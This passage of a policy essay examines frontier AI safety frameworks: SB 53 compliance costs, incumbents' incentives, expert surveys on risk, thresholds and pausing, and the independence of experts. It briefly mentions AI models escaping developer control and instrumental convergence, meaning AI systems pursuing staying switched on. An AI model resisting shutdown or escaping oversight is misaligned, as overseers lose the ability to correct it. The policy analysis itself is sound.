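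The reply is less convincing from groups that resist those other laws. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, contained new discrimination standards. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53. A coalition led by CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, called these standards "unworkable, unnecessary, and unjustified" and argued that the bill would fail to protect anyone from bias. A trade group can oppose one bill without opposing all protection against discrimination, but the argument for leaving everyday harms out of the frameworks gets weaker if laws on those harms fail or are diluted. Birhane and colleagues make a similar complaint about Europe, where the Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it had fully come into force.

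### Who bears the cost of compliance

SB 53's direct costs fall mostly on large companies, although such companies may support safety rules because smaller rivals will find them harder to follow. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the full duties applied to five companies when Newsom signed the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A developer that trains an equally large model but has annual revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish a framework, but it must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. A start-up that trains only smaller models has none of these duties.

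The act may still favour some large companies over others. Its sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, a company that already has a detailed framework and the staff to run it has little more to do, while a large rival without them has to catch up. Anthropic was the only one of the five to support the bill publicly. Its support is consistent both with wanting an advantage over less careful rivals and with believing that the rules were good for safety.

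Growing companies may also find compliance relatively expensive. If it cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025%. Even so, the smaller company would already be spending far more than $5 million on training its models.

The trade groups' request to cover smaller developers fits the suspicion about incumbents better, because it would have extended the bill's costs to companies that were otherwise exempt. But the groups also had a reasonable safety argument, since a small developer can build a dangerous model, and Newsom had made the same point in his veto. Lawmakers instead raised the revenue threshold and exempted more companies. TechNet's opposition to audits in AB 1018 fits the suspicion less well. An audit has some fixed costs, so a large company that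 mainly wanted to burden its smaller rivals might have welcomed one.

The frameworks could protect incumbents more if governments made the safeguards in them compulsory. Many of these safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, stop working once a company publishes its model weights. The verified shutdown procedures that California's officials proposed in November would raise the same problem. Such rules would favour companies that keep their models private, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules might still be justified, because a model that nobody can withdraw may be more dangerous.

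So far, the clearest benefit to the large companies is that they have avoided stricter rules. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum fine for an incident that kills or injures 50 people is $20,000 per person. Victims might be able to sue for more. Transformer suggests that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, which would help victims of a company that had broken its own promises. But if most frameworks were weak, a court that relied on industry practice would set a low standard, and the people harmed would bear more of the cost.

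## Whether experts agree on what the frameworks assume

Courts and regulators that rely on industry practice assume that the industry has good reasons for it, and agreement among independent experts would be one such reason. Experts might agree on procedures, such as testing a model before release, or on substance, such as how much risk is tolerable and when a company should stop. Surveys show wide agreement on procedures but much less on substance, partly because researchers have seldom asked about it.

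### A survey from before the frameworks

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should behave. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers at GovAI ran the survey in spring 2023, more than four months before Anthropic published the first framework. They invited 92 people, and 51 replied (55.4%). Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

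On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement was 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits.

These are all procedures. One statement came closer to a substantive standard: companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". It averaged 1.6, but "sufficiently" does not specify which capabilities would justify a pause. Someone who would pause for a model that helps novices make a known pathogen could strongly agree, and so could someone who would pause only for a model that can escape its developer's control. Respondents also thought that companies should publish the level of risk they are willing to take, but the survey had no question about what that level should be.

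Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and called the result "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details later. They described a process in which companies try out practices, the best become standard, and legislators put the standards into law. They wanted the survey to help with the second step, so it was partly an attempt to build consensus as well as measure it.

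About half of the respondents, 25, worked at AI companies. They agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16. That may be because they knew the technology better, but some of the statements also came from what companies were already doing or planning, so some staff were rating their own employers' policies. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Another of the 33 was Karnofsky, who helped design responsible scaling policies. The researchers acknowledged that their list probably favoured people they knew, and suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and specialists from aviation and nuclear power.

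Respondents' support extended beyond what companies already did to include internal audit teams and chief risk officers, which the companies did not appear to have in 2023 and which most frameworks still did not provide for in 2025.

### How large experts think the danger is

The case for a framework depends on catastrophe being likely enough to justify the effort. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks.

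At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone could think that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that public talk of 50% is exaggerated. But this overlap makes the 77% figure poor evidence of support for any particular safeguard.

Field found two broad outlooks among respondents. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and turn off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Many knew little about safety research, and 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.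 But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

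Participants' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new measures. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, or 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Individual estimates differed sharply, most of all on how likely the extreme outcomes were.

Five risks stayed at 10% or more even with pragmatic efforts: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Most frameworks address the first two but leave out the other three. The panel therefore only partly supports the companies' choice of risks. But Saeri and colleagues think inequality and concentrated power are matters for competition policy and labour protection rather than for companies' safety teams.

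The panel's estimates may be too high. Some participants volunteered, and people who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people.

### How much danger is tolerable

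Even if experts agreed on the size of a risk, they might disagree about whether to accept it. Two experts could both put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and one might continue developing AI for the sake of new medicines while the other would stop.

Other industries have official limits on acceptable risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many systems for managing risk. This is their own judgement. They did not ask the panel to name a limit or say which safeguards work.

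The most relevant evidence on thresholds comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers were split on "red lines". The interviewers defined these as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which makes them much the same as capability thresholds.

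Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. For example, a score on a programming test is easy to check but may be weak evidence about whether AI research is about to speed up beyond human control. Another participant worried that a limit set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be worthless.

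Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. This is again agreement on a procedure, and people who want the same reports can still disagree about what a government should do after reading them.

There is even less evidence on pausing. In the 2025 survey, Field asked when developers should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", but there was little consensus within or between professions. The question was about the general pace of development, so the answers do not show which test result would persuade someone to stop.

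Lists of participants can make agreement on thresholds look wider than it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges more than 30 people from universities, companies, civil society and government who took part in workshops, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. Such disclaimers are routine, and they mean that taking part is not evidence of support.

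### What the International AI Safety Report could agree on

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February, is the broadest expert statement on the frameworks. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

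The writers agreed that the frameworks are the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but that they vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. They considered the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply.

Bengio and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk in their report. They wrote that acceptable levels may differ between regions, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Policy recommendations were outside their remit, so the absence of a limit does not prove that they tried and failed to agree on one. But companies cannot cite the report as an endorsement of their thresholds.

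The report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Eight months later he took a public position that went much further than anything in it.

### Those who think the frameworks allow too much

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, including those Bengio had trained. In it, he recalls believing for years what he "needed to believe" to continue work he loved. If company specialists reason the same way, they could sincerely judge their employer's safeguards adequate when an outsider would not. But motivated reasoning can affect anyone with a stake in the answer, including critics who have built a reputation on their warnings.

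A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in search of a more cautious company (The Brussels Times, 2026, *They're 'playing with our lives'*). He accused both companies of "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Some key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to keep building the technology. In the days after Coxon's post, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

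Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. If Benton is right about competition, a better-written framework will not solve the problem, since the company that writes it faces the same pressure when it has to comply. Benton still supports testing and chose to work for an evaluator.

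A more fundamental objection is that frameworks license dangerous development. A policy that states when a company will stop also implies that it may continue until then. If the threshold is too high, or the tests miss the dangerous ability, the company can cause a disaster while following its policy and appearing responsible. Some people who wanted an immediate pause made similar complaints in 2023, although the frameworks' designers had hoped to win their support. By September 2026, some legislators wanted to suspend AI development until there was federal oversight, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

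Defenders of frameworks can answer that companies would have built the same models anyway, with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's work on jailbreaks supports this for one company. But it does not settle the broader objection that frameworks made a halt less likely by offering governments an easier alternative. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the frameworks.

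### Those who think catastrophe is overstated

Some experts reject the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to almost 100% for the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Christiano, another designer of responsible scaling policies, puts it at about 50%. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and none is a measurement. But they show that something other than agreement on the danger must unite the experts who support testing.

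Some of Field's respondents thought that focusing on the kind of catastrophe the frameworks address distracted from other harms. One considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" a more pressing risk than AI destroying humanity. Another thought that people neglected slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. A better threshold for biological weapons would not address what these critics see as the main problem.

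Others doubted that advanced AI was near. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. AI has advanced quickly in the 21 months or more since those answers were given, so a new survey might produce quite different results. That progress weakens the argument that AGI is remote, but not the argument that frameworks overlook more ordinary harms, which more capable models could also worsen.

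### How independent the experts are

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. On one question in a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range among people at a public event at Harvard who answered an adapted version of the question. The slightly different wording and advances in AI between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

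The four main studies of experts recruited their participants in different ways and asked them different things.

| Study | Invited | Took part | How researchers found them | What the answers mainly measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 51 | Chosen organisations and individual experts | Support for procedures |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | Mostly authors of conference papers | Beliefs about the danger |
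| Field and colleagues, 2026 | 182 | 25 | Papers, workshops and personal contacts | Expectations of automated research, views on red lines |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 826 directly, others by open call | 272 | Database, colleagues' suggestions and volunteers | Size of each risk, who should act |

Some experts also contributed to several of these documents, so counting each document as a separate expert opinion would count those people more than once. Jessica Newman of Berkeley and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge answered the 2023 survey, contributed to the Delphi study, and helped to write or review the *International AI Safety Report*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft alongside academics, one of whom lists both a university and Anthropic as employers. Six of its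 authors, including Bengio, also wrote for or advised the *International AI Safety Report*.

Researchers who work in the same place also seem to think alike. Those interviewed by Field and colleagues generally said their coworkers shared their views. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff may have been better informed, because they had used the newest models. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that a researcher who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

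Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, which reduces the influence of status, and the process can clear up misunderstandings. But they see the group's answers before revising their own, so their final judgements are not fully independent. The first-round answers are better evidence of what each expert thought alone.

Researchers could run a more useful survey by describing a model, its test results and its safeguards, then asking each participant whether to release it, restrict it or stop development, and what result would change that answer. They could draw participants at random from several fields, including biosecurity and aviation safety, collect the answers before any discussion, and report separately on people who have worked for or received money from AI companies. If specialists with no such ties chose the same stopping points as company staff, that would be much better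 evidence of consensus than another survey in which nearly everyone supports testing.
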